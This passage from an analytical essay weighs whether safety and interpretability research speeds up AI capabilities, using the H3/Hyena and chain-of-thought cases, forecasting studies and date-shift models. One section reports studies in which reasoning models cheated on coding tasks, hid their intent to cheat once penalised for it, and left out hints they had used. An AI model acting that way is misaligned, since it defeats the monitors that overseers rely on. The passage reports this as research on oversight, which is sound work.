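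The table compares H3 with an older state space layer. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Layer | Induction-head task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | Not applicable |

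On its own, H3 beat the older layer by 3.0 points, which suggests that the tasks were a useful guide for the designers. But only the hybrids, which kept two attention layers, beat the transformer. The H3 hybrid beat it by 1.0 point and the hybrid with the older layer by 0.8, even though the older layer scored barely above the 5% expected from guessing on the induction-head task. The two attention layers can presumably do the copying, so it matters much less whether the other layers can.

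In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) made the tasks harder. H3, which had been almost perfect at recall over 20 tokens, scored 0.6% over 131,000 tokens, while their new design, Hyena, scored 97.2%. At 355 million parameters, Hyena used about 18% less training computation than a transformer and came within 0.1 perplexity points of it, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.2. It saved almost no computation at the smaller size they tried. If the gain held at the frontier and every developer adopted Hyena at once, it would equal about a month and a half of growth in training computation, at the 4.1-fold annual rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite.

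Hazy Research, the Stanford group behind both designs, wrote in its 2023 blog post *Hyena Hierarchy* that the work "would not have been possible without" several lines of research, including work on the mechanisms of transformers. The group was in the best position to know, but researchers are often generous with such credit, and in the same sentence the group also thanked people who worked on long sequences and convolutions.

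Tri Dao of the H3 team was also one of two authors on *Mamba* (2023), which used two artificial tasks to motivate its design. One was the induction-head task. The other, selective copying, modified an old memory test for recurrent networks so that a network couldn't pass by counting positions. Gating like H3's helped only partly. Letting the network choose what to remember based on the token it was reading solved the task, and this became Mamba's main idea. The old memory test therefore contributed at least as much to that idea as interpretability did.

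Later developers mixed such layers with attention. Together AI built *StripedHyena 7B* by grafting parts of transformers and Hyena together, and claimed better quality than transformers at every training budget it tried. Nvidia's Nemotron-H models of 2025 use a later version of Mamba in place of most attention layers. In Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, the developers of another hybrid argue that such models can learn a wider range of functions than transformers can. The influence of the Stanford designs on large open models is therefore well documented, but companies that keep their architectures private may or may not use hybrids.

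### Whether the designers needed the finding

Associative recall is much older than the study of induction heads. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) traces it to models of memory from 1969 and 1982, and mentions that researchers tested recurrent networks on it in 2014 and 2016. Fu and colleagues took their version of the task from a 2016 paper and based H3 loosely on linear attention, which also predates the Anthropic study. The study gave researchers a reason to choose these tasks over dozens of others. This is a guess, but another group might have chosen them within months anyway.

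The tasks also turned out to be misleadingly easy. Arora and colleagues, who included Poli, trained 17 models and found that the new designs still trailed transformers. They then calculated how much of the gap came from recall:

share of gap = p × (extra loss on recall tokens) / (extra loss on all tokens)

Here *p* is the fraction of tokens that complete a pair already seen in the same text, excluding pairs that were common in training. That fraction was 6.4%. For H3 at about 360 million parameters, the extra loss was 0.88 on those tokens and 0.09 overall, so recall explains 0.064 × 0.88 / 0.09, or about 63% of the gap. The paper reports 65.8%, using unrounded figures. Recall explained an average of 82% of the gap across the designs. A transformer with 70 million parameters was better at recall than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

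The earlier tasks required only one recall per text, from a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens, whereas real text requires many recalls from a large vocabulary. Arora and colleagues found that adding a little attention, aimed at repeated pairs, closed most of the gap. Improving recall is therefore a reason to build hybrids, but other groups had already built some without this finding. The harder test that Arora's team designed is still used, for example in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025).

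### The argument over publishing

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, recalls that concern about H3 on Twitter was one reason he and Marius Hobbhahn wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* in 2023. (Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour through its internal parts.) They argued that the answer varies from case to case, depending mainly on how much a result helps alignment compared with capabilities. A commenter replied that interpretability wasn't especially likely to increase capabilities, so it needed no more caution than any other research. Another guessed that publication norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by around 10%.

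*Interpretability externalities case study*, a forum post about H3, predicted that H3 and Hyena probably wouldn't shorten timelines much because such architectures were unlikely to become the state of the art. It still treated the case as evidence that understanding AI systems better can advance their capabilities. The recent hybrids make the prediction look less likely to hold, although part of their performance comes from the attention layers they kept.

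One commenter on the post thought that most exploratory interpretability is net harmful, because an advance can serve either capabilities or alignment, and alignment is harder and has fewer people working on it. They recommended studying only things that bear directly on alignment, such as a model's values. Someone else pointed out that this doesn't follow. If capabilities are easier to improve because there are many ways to do it, one more way may add little, while a single workable approach to a hard alignment problem could matter a lot. A capabilities team with five other routes to the same gain would have got there soon anyway, so the extra route would give it little lead time.

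Chan knew of earlier papers that credited interpretability for an improvement, but none that had contributed to state-of-the-art models. A commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* likewise thought nobody had yet used interpretability to make a "major counterfactual contribution to capabilities", and warned against judging a technique by the paper that introduces it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues instead that sustained study of attention has led to many fundamental improvements, and gives attention sinks as an example. These are tokens, often the first in a text, that receive a lot of attention even when they are irrelevant.

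The attention-sink case seems to be stronger evidence of adoption than H3. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models of 2025, each attention head has a learned adjustment that lets it attend to nothing, and the model card cites the research on sinks. OpenAI didn't publish how much the adjustment improved the models. The research was mostly about efficiency, so whether it counts against safety-minded interpretability depends on how broadly one defines the field.

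Researchers have also used interpretability directly in training. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (*Persona Vectors*, 2025) found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. They pushed the model along an unwanted direction during fine-tuning, which made it less likely to acquire the trait from the data. The method has a clear safety use in small open models, but a developer could also use it to train in any trait it wanted.

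### Showing the working

Step-by-step reasoning in language models started outside research. In the summer of 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, found that the model did better at arithmetic when a character worked through the problem in steps. In November 2021, *Show Your Work*, by Nye and colleagues, described models trained to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. Two months later, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues at Google got similar behaviour without any training by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. This raised the score of Google's largest model on a set of school maths problems from 17.9% to 56.9%. In May 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, by Kojima and colleagues, reported that the phrase "Let's think step by step" could replace the examples.

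The dates give decent evidence about lead time. Users and at least three research groups arrived at versions of the idea within two years, and trying it took almost no resources. Nobody knows how long the last group would have taken without the earlier papers, but it seems unlikely that any one of those papers brought the idea forward by more than a year.

None of this work was primarily about safety. Alignment researchers became interested because people can check the reasoning a model writes out. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared two ways of training a model to judge solutions to maths problems. Outcome supervision trains the judge only on whether the final answer is right, while process supervision trains it on human labels for every step. The process-supervised judge estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies these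 probabilities to score the solution. If it gives four steps 0.95, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.95, the solution scores 0.34, even if the final answer is right.

For each problem, a model wrote 1,860 solutions and each judge picked one. The process-supervised judge picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, and the outcome-supervised judge for 72.4%. OpenAI presented the research partly as alignment work, since process supervision rewards reasoning that people endorse. It called the result a "negative alignment tax", meaning the safer method also performed better.

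In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Several people who worked on the 2023 paper also worked on o1, so the paper probably had some influence, but OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to show how much. Other evidence suggests that reasoning models didn't need process supervision. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried rewarding individual steps with little success, partly because it was hard to tell whether a step was correct. It built its R1 model mostly by rewarding correct final answers. But DeepSeek already knew from o1 that such a model was possible, which may have saved it more time than any single technique.

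### What reasoning was worth

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the compute-equivalent gain of o1 over GPT-4o, the non-reasoning model it probably came from. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's models against their pretraining compute, and used it to convert the difference in scores into a multiple of compute. The gain was about 9x on a test of PhD-level science questions. Across benchmarks and pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10x, with a range from 1x to 100x.

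Part of this gain comes from spending more computation on each answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking turned on, and Epoch AI attributes roughly half the gain to the extra computation and half to the training. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models do best on problems with answers that are easy to check, and benchmarks tend to use such problems, so the gain on ordinary work could be smaller.

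At the same 4.1-fold growth rate, a tenfold gain equals about 20 months of growth in training computation. That gain combines reasoning training and longer thinking, so estimating the 2023 paper's contribution requires dividing it. If process supervision accounted for a twentieth of the gain on a logarithmic scale, it contributed a factor of 1.12, or about a month of growth. If it accounted for half, it contributed a factor of 3.2, or about ten months. The smaller share is easier to defend because DeepSeek managed without process supervision, but the published record doesn't rule out either. Both estimates also assume that nobody else would have supplied the same help.

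### Reading the reasoning

Reasoning models also brought a safety benefit. In 2025, OpenAI researchers (Baker and colleagues) used a second model to monitor a reasoning model for cheating on coding tasks. The monitor caught 95% of one class of cheating when it could read the model's reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the model's actions.

The reasoning is only partly reliable, though. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether the models mentioned the hints they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and R1 39%. Baker and colleagues found that when they penalised a model for thinking about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention. More than 40 researchers, some from leading AI companies, warned later that year that developers could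 easily lose the ability to monitor reasoning.

In December 2025 another OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use hadn't made reasoning much harder to monitor, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. This is encouraging, but later models could still become harder to monitor if developers reward reasoning for looking good or switch to designs that reason without writing text.

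The warning also made process supervision look riskier. Training models to produce reasoning that people approve of had seemed attractive in 2023, but by 2025 it seemed that a model under this pressure might learn to hide what overseers most need to see. Lightman and colleagues had used their judge only to select solutions, which doesn't put the same pressure on a model. A person judging whether the 2023 paper was good on balance might have said yes when it came out, become less sure after o1 raised capabilities, and seen benefits again once monitors started catching models that cheated.

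### Where the records run out

| Link | Interpretability and new architectures | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the safety-related work | Documented for the choice of tests, claimed for the designs | Guessed for process supervision |
| Technical gain | Measured at about 1.2 for Hyena in one small model | Estimated at 1 to 100 for reasoning models as a whole |
| Adoption | Documented in large open models, unknown in closed ones | Documented at several leading companies |
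| Lead time | Guessed | Guessed, with some evidence from repeated discovery |
| Safety benefit | Shown in small experiments | Shown in tests, but easy to lose |

The interpretability history is better documented, because each design team named the earlier work it used. Step-by-step reasoning had the larger effect, but credit for it is harder to divide because the decisive work happened inside companies. Companies have the strongest reasons to keep quiet about the techniques that matter most, so the influences that outsiders can document may generally tend to be the smaller ones.

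Adoption also depends partly on luck. The commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* noted that, before a technique has clear results, a company's decision to invest in it depends on things like what appeals to its research leaders and whether a good engineer is free. With the same papers but different staff, companies might have adopted architectures based on H3 much more widely, or not at all.

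### Cases that people remember

People write case histories about research that led to something, not about interpretability papers that few people cited and no engineer used. H3 attracted attention because its designers said in print that interpretability had helped them, but an engineer at an AI company could use a finding and never mention it. The known cases therefore leave out the many papers that had no effect and some that had the largest effects.

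Chan raised a related problem in the discussion of H3. Since so few proposed improvements last, each failure provides very little information, but a single success could matter a great deal. Suppose we want to know whether one interpretability-inspired design in 50 succeeds at the frontier, or one in 500. Five failures in a row have a 90% chance of happening in the first case and a 99% chance in the second, so they hardly help us tell the two apart. Yet if each success brings a milestone forward by 50 days, each design brings it forward on average by one day in the first case and by about two and a half hours in the second.

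A better sample would include papers whether or not they led to successes. Researchers could list every interpretability paper from one conference in 2022, decide in advance what would count as use, and follow all of the papers for several years. They would still miss private use, but even an incomplete count would be more useful to the oversight team than the story of H3, because it would show how often papers like the team's lead to nothing.

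## Forecasts and surveys of which research will matter

The oversight team has to decide what to do with its draft now, and a count like that would take years. In the meantime, it can ask people to predict what will happen to the paper. How much weight their predictions deserve depends on how accurate similar predictions have been. Accuracy is easy to check for some outcomes. An experiment can show within weeks whether an idea works, and citations build up over a few years, but nobody ever finds out for certain what a piece of research was worth.

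### Whether an idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a forecasting test from conference papers. Each question describes two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, and asks which one did better on more of the original paper's benchmarks. At least one idea in every test pair came out after June 2024, their main model's training data cutoff.

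Wen and colleagues recruited 25 language-processing researchers, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 pairs from their own areas. The researchers took about nine minutes over each pair. Their majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 (48.9%), which is no better than guessing. The most accurate person on each topic did better, with a combined score of 60.0%, but this overstates their accuracy because Wen and colleagues used the same 45 pairs to pick them.

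The experts also agreed with each other only a little more than they would have by chance. Each one matched the majority of their group 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would match their majority about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward it.

Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It got 64.4% of the experts' pairs right and 77% of the full set of 1,585. The experts judged only 45 pairs, so their score and the model's score on those pairs could each easily be off by 14 points, and the model's lead is uncertain. The 77% is a much more reliable estimate of how often the model predicts which idea a paper will report as the winner. The reported winner may not be the better idea, because researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

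The system was also tested on 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. The system chose correctly 63.6% of the time, which random guessing would match or beat about one time in twelve.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) later used many more pairs of ideas in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They collected 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and trained a small model that chose the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. However, their main test pairs cover the same years as their training pairs, so this is a weaker test of forecasting.

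A forecaster can pick the better of two ideas without knowing how much better it is, but estimating a date shift requires the size of the gain. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested predictions of size. They had language models propose changes to working programs for tasks such as predicting taxi fares or spotting toxic comments. Five leading models predicted the score after each change, and the researchers trained the changed programs to check the predictions.

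Across 269 ideas, the best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right 82% of the time. Its R² was 0.49, meaning its predictions and the real outcomes shared about half of their variation. The worst model, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13. Opus 5.5's R² ranged from 0.94 on toxic comments to 0.39 on dog breeds.

Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. When an idea improved a score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. This need not be a bias, because a forecaster who can't tell which ideas will do best should predict modest changes for all of them, and some will then beat the prediction. Someone who relies on a forecast needs to know how large the real change is when the model predicts a given size. The slope of real change on predicted change is R² divided by the slope of predicted on real, or 0.49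 / 0.61, which is about 0.8. A predicted improvement of one standard deviation therefore meant a real one of about 0.8 on average, so the predictions were, if anything, slightly too large.

The oversight team can measure its own saving, so it has little need to forecast it. Such forecasts could be more useful for estimating lead time. If the team hears that two other groups are trying different routes to the same saving, the chance that either route works affects how long the team's lead will last. The best available forecasters seem to predict this better than guessing would, but the tests so far have covered published methods and small programs, not half-finished projects at frontier scale.

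### Whether other researchers will take notice

Researchers can ignore an idea even if it works. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of what a research community will pursue in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* A system reads a field's papers up to some date and lists up to five ideas, and a language model then judges whether researchers took them up in later papers. In 624 trials over 52 topics, the small Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1, while a later Qwen model scored lower.

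A separate check found that Qwen2.5 made broader forecasts, but it couldn't show how much of the advantage came from this. More generally, a forecast such as "Someone will use a second model to improve oversight" is very likely to come true but gives the team almost no information about its own method. A forecast about that method would be useful, but it is much harder to get right.

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tested how consistently reviewers judge papers by sending about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the 2014 committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (26%). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) gives 203 of 882 (23.0%) for 2021.

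In 2021 the committees accepted an average of 22.7% of these papers. If they had picked papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%

so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. The 23.0% is also a little generous, because it counts as agreement 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the disagreement rate is 26.6%.

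Much of the agreement was about which papers to reject. In both years, when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. The committees agreed even less about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random selection would have produced an overlap of about one. This is discouraging for anyone trying to estimate downstream effects, because people worry most about the rare paper that changes the field.

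When the organisers asked the people in charge of the disputed papers about these disagreements, 48% of the answers were that the paper could have been either accepted or rejected. A survey suggests that authors also have trouble judging their own papers. The typical author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, when the real rate was about 25%. When co-authors ranked their joint papers, they disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. The members of the oversight team know their draft better than any reviewer does, but they might still disagree about where it ranks among their own papers.

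### Whether it will be cited

Cortes and Lawrence had run the 2014 conference, and they went back to its data seven years later. They began by splitting each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + harshness of the reviewer + personal opinion of this paper

In the fitted model, the part of a score that all of a paper's reviewers share had a variance of 1.28, and the part that reflects personal opinion had a variance of 1.27. So even after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that the paper's other reviewers didn't share.

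They then looked up how often other papers had cited each submission, and took the logarithm so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate. The last column below is the squared correlation, or the share of the variation in citations that the score accounts for.

| What the reviewers scored | Papers | Correlation with citations | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 | 0.3% |
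| Potential for major impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 | 2.6% |
| Their own confidence in the review | 414 accepted | 0.25 | 6% |
| Quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 | 5% |

Among accepted papers, quality scores did not detectably predict later citations. Reviewers' answers to a separate question about potential impact were slightly better predictors. Reviewers' confidence was the best predictor, perhaps because clearly written papers are easier both to judge and to cite.

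Reviewers' opinions may still have some value despite these results. Nearly all accepted papers had high scores, and a correlation is hard to find when one of the two quantities barely varies. Among the rejected papers, scores were somewhat related to citations, so reviewers seem better at spotting weak work than at telling which good work will matter. But they also made some large mistakes, including rejecting a paper that went on to collect more citations than all but two of the papers they accepted.

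Conference reviewers were mostly judging whether a paper was sound and interesting, and they had several others to review, so their reviews are not the best possible forecasts of which research will matter. Someone who waited a year and looked at the early citations would surely do better, but by then the oversight team would have published.

Seven years may not be long enough either. Gregor Mendel published his work on inheritance in 1866, and biologists paid little attention to it until 1900. A forecaster who predicted in 1870 that it would be forgotten would have looked right for 30 years. Machine learning moves faster but has had similar, smaller cases, such as Baidu's 2017 results on scaling, which many people ignored until GPT-3 came out. Even a perfect forecast of citations would be weak evidence about how much AI companies use the research internally.

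### What a piece of research is worth

For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Nuño Sempere asked six researchers connected with effective altruism to compare the value of 15 works directly. The works ranged from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The researchers used an app that showed them two works at a time, and they estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other. They were meant to judge the difference each work had made to the world, and they spent an hour or two on the task.

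The app fixed the value of one paper, on ways that targets can go wrong, at 1. It calculated every other value by following chains of comparisons back to that paper. Suppose one chain puts a work at 60 times the value of the reference paper, another puts it at 20 times, and a direct comparison puts it at 25 times. The app would take the geometric mean, the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, which is about 31.

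The six people ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable some were than others. For Fin Moorhouse, the most valuable work was worth about 130,000 times (10^5.1) as much as the least valuable. For Gavin Leech, it was worth about 4 trillion times (10^12.6) as much.

Individuals also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's step-by-step comparisons implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly he said 33. Leech was mostly consistent because he was trying to be, but for one pair of works, one series of his comparisons implied a ratio of 10 and another implied 50,000.

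Later that year Sempere ran *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, which covered nine grants and had six participants, most of whom had taken part in the earlier experiment. This time they gave ranges, once using the app and once by comparing each grant with a larger reference point, such as a year of Paul Christiano's work. For many grants, a participant's 90% ranges from the two methods didn't overlap, so at least one of them must have been far too narrow.

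The participants then talked for an hour and estimated again, and their new ranges mostly overlapped. Sempere treats this as only weak evidence of accuracy, since people in a discussion may defer to whoever sounds most confident. Some of the overlap also came from very wide ranges, such as one participant's range of 0.1 to 1,000 for one grant.

The contradictions show that a single quick answer can't be trusted to within a factor of ten, and sometimes not to within a factor of a thousand. The works may still have a definite value that someone could estimate, just as a room has a definite size even though people who measured it by eye would contradict themselves. Sempere points out that more time might have helped.

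Consistent answers wouldn't prove much either, because anyone can produce them by writing down their early answers and multiplying to get the later ones. Cortes and Lawrence make a similar point about reviewers, who would agree perfectly if they all accepted the papers with the most references.

One of the six, Linch Zhang, gave a better reason for doubting the answers. He said he had very little intuition for how much a piece of research had mattered unless he had thought about it deeply, because most of the impact depends on whether some very specific thing happened. For example, Shannon's paper might have mattered because its version of information theory arrived before another, making a dangerous approach to AI more or less likely. Christiano and Habryka couldn't settle the same question about lead time for RLHF, and the participants here had a few minutes for each comparison.

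### Whether a ranking is enough

The team may not need absolute values. Sempere suggests that relative values may stay the same when absolute ones change. If we learn that the future is ten times as large as we thought, every project that protects it becomes ten times as valuable, but the projects' ranking doesn't change.

The data from the 15 works allow a partial test. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, reanalysed them with the model

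log(stated ratio) = log(value of A) − log(value of B) + error

and measured how well the six people's fitted values agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.70. Pairs of people ranged from 0.40 to 0.91. Moss was impressed by this, and it is certainly better than the raw contradictions suggest. But the list ran from a forum comment to one of the most important papers of the twentieth century, and it would be surprising if sensible people didn't agree about that.

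The oversight team would want to compare papers that are much more alike. For five of the six people, a single comparison was typically off by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.8 (0.86 to 1.04 in natural logarithms). If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.87 on that log scale, a person who on balance thinks one paper is 100 times as valuable as another will almost never reverse their order, but one who thinks it is twice as valuable will do so about 21% of the time. These figures cover only the inconsistency between one person's answers, and disagreements between people add to it.

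Combining everyone's answers still leaves uncertainty about how much more one paper is worth than another. Moss's 95% interval for Shannon's paper runs from 44 to 10,740 times the value of the reference paper, so the group was confident that Shannon's paper was worth more but had little idea how much more. Moss suspects that the true uncertainty differs from what this interval shows, partly because it is hard to say how soon someone else would have invented information theory.

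A more basic problem with rankings is that, when research can do harm, the relative value of two papers doesn't determine which is better. Suppose the optimistic probability function from the earlier example gives the oversight paper a value of +0.5 and another safety paper a value of +1, while the pessimistic function gives them −0.5 and −1. The other paper is worth exactly twice as much on both functions, yet it is better on the optimistic function and worse on the pessimistic one. Ranking papers by relative value doesn't require knowing the scale of their values, but it does require knowing the sign.

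Sempere's participants disagreed about how far some of the AI safety grants could have negative value (one gave a range from −16 to 54). His method of averaging their estimates failed because a geometric mean doesn't work for a mix of positive and negative numbers.

A ranking can therefore help a team choose among projects it already believes are good, especially when they differ a lot. But to decide whether to publish the oversight paper, the team needs to know whether publishing is better or worse than withholding it, which has a value of zero by definition. Comparing the paper with others can't show this unless the team knows whether at least one of them has positive or negative value.

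### How well experts predict AI progress

Some of what the team needs to know is about AI as a whole, such as how soon a milestone would arrive anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts of this kind in a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and "superforecasters", who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. In the first three rounds, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words to explain their answers.

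The fourth round covered how the growing use of AI would affect AI research. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some experts expect AI-driven improvements in building AI to cause an explosion in capabilities. If they are right, past trends will be a poor guide to when future advances will come. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, on a round held in April and May 2026, reports that within nine months experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact. Recent progress may have surprised them, but the change doesn't show how far off their earlier forecasts were.

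Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a different set of predictions with the results. The median forecast was about right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, fairly close on two other benchmarks, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Judging from their explanations, forecasters underestimated the Cybench scores partly because they hadn't extended the existing trend.

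Errors like these carry over into the estimate for a single paper, since a given saving amounts to fewer weeks when the field moves faster. But an expert who predicts benchmark scores perfectly may still have no idea what one paper contributed to them. The trend already includes the effects of thousands of papers, and an expert can extend it without knowing which ones mattered.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

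People learn to forecast by finding out when they were wrong. The language models that did well at picking ideas had learned from thousands of past results, and they did much worse without that training. Nobody can train a person or a model this way to predict how a paper will affect when advanced AI arrives, because there are no past results to learn from.

In *How do we know that "good research" is good?*, Ruby (2024) writes that research can be judged by whether it works or by whether other researchers vouch for it. Ruby thinks that research on aligning AI systems far more capable than people can only be judged the second way, since nobody can yet try the methods on such a system. The opinions of respected researchers then rest on the opinions of other respected researchers. The experiments with NeurIPS committees and the 15 works suggest that such opinions identify poor work fairly well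 and the best work much less well.

Even waiting until advanced AI arrives wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose two forecasters give a 62% chance that a milestone arrives by 2035 if the oversight team publishes. One thinks the chance would be 60% if the team withheld the paper, and the other thinks it would be 42%, so their estimates of the paper's effect differ tenfold, at 2 and 20 percentage points. The team publishes and the milestone arrives in 2034. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1. Both forecasters get (1 − 0.62)², or about 0.14, because they disagreed only about what would happen if the team withheld the paper, which nobody can observe.

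Forecasts of adoption are easier to test than forecasts of dates. Fifty safety teams could each toss a coin to decide whether to release a method now or in a year. Forecasters would predict how much more often developers would use the early group's methods after 12 months, and then learn whether they were right. The teams might refuse, and companies would have to reveal what they use, but the experiment is possible in principle because each paper has its own record of use. It couldn't test forecasts of a milestone's date in the same way, because all fifty papers would affect the same milestone, which arrives only once. Someone would still have to calculate how much a given amount of adoption changes the date.

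## Quantitative models: from a technical gain to a date and a risk

For a technique that saves computation, the basic calculation is short. It needs the compute-equivalent gain *g*, which is 1.5 for the oversight method, and R, the factor by which the frontier's effective compute grows each year. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose a milestone arrives when effective compute reaches a certain level. Adopting the method then brings it forward by the time the field would otherwise have taken to grow by a factor of *g*:

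date shift = ln g / ln R years

Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold annual growth in training computation. They also reconstruct 3,360-fold progress in algorithms over eleven years, or about 2.1-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives an R of 8.6 and a date shift of 69 days. If only computation grows, R is 4.1 and the shift is 105 days.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of 4 to 5 for computation and 3, 3.5 or 10 for algorithms. The highest estimates give an R of 50 and a shift of 38 days. Because the formula uses the logarithm of R, an error of a factor of 12 in R would change the shift by less than a factor of three.

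Some people think this kind of calculation misses the main danger. Conjecture, an AI safety company, argues in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that a small early push on an exponential curve can have large consequences later. In the discussion of the post, someone defending it gave the example of a discovery worth $2 billion in extra investment, which would grow to far more in ten years if it compounded at 20% a year. A commenter replied that thinking about compounding adds nothing on an exponential, and that it is enough to estimate how long everyone else would have taken to make the same progress.

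The $2 billion does grow to $12.4 billion. But if total investment starts at $100 billion and also grows by 20% a year, the extra money stays at 2% of the total, and the field stays about 40 days ahead. The commenter was right about exponential growth, but AI progress may not stay exponential.

### What lead time and adoption do to the 69 days

The formula assumes that every frontier developer adopts the method at once, that the milestone arrives before anyone else would have found the same saving, and that progress doesn't feed back on itself. The second assumption matters most for a milestone that is years away.

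Let L be the lead time and T the time from publication to the milestone if the team publishes. If T is longer than L, someone else would have supplied the saving before the milestone, and the date shift is zero. Otherwise the shift is the shorter of ln g / ln R and L − T.

| Lead time | Milestone arrives after | Date shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 69 days |
| 1 year | 11 months | About 30 days |
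| 6 months | 5 years | None |

In the middle row, a rival would have found the saving a month after the milestone's new date, so the paper can't have brought the milestone forward by more than a month. A team that doesn't know when the milestone will come can average over the possible dates. With a lead time of one year and a 10% chance that the milestone falls within that year, the expected shift is about six days.

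Partial adoption reduces the shift too, though not always in proportion. If the leading developer ignores the method and a rival three weeks behind adopts it, the rival overtakes and the milestone comes 48 days early. If the rival is three months behind, it still reaches the milestone second and the date doesn't move.

The method may also apply to only part of training. A gain of 1.5 saves a third of the computation. If developers can use the method for only a fifth of a training run, it saves a fifteenth of the total, so *g* falls to 1.07 and the shift falls to 12 days.

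### Money drawn in by visible success

A paper can also change how much people spend. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post by the research group AI Impacts, lists several ways AI progress leads to more progress. Better systems bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, and generate useful data. Frightening systems could slow progress by provoking regulation.

The date-shift formula applies to extra money if the increase is permanent and buys proportionally more computation. Under those conditions, the 2–5% increase that Christiano and Habryka discussed for ChatGPT would bring a milestone forward by 3 to 8 days, somewhat less than Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks. A lasting increase of 0.1%, which would still be a lot for one technical paper, would bring it forward by about four hours.

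The effect is larger if success raises the growth rate instead of the level. If the growth rate, ln R, rises by 1%, a milestone five years away comes 18 days sooner and one ten years away comes 36 days sooner. Conjecture's worry about compounding is justified in this case, because the shift keeps growing for as long as the faster growth lasts.

Nobody has measured which of these happens. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors fund most of the companies' spending. They call for estimates of how a given capability improvement changes the terms on which companies can raise that money. Until those estimates exist, it seems reasonable to treat the investment effect as negligible for a paper about catching errors, and as possibly the largest effect for a demonstration that makes the news.

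### Whether early progress gets paid back

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists reasons people have given for thinking faster progress is safer. One is that speeding up now might force later progress to be correspondingly slower. This is a version of the overhang argument, that holding capabilities back leaves unused potential, such as better chips, which developers later exploit in a rush.

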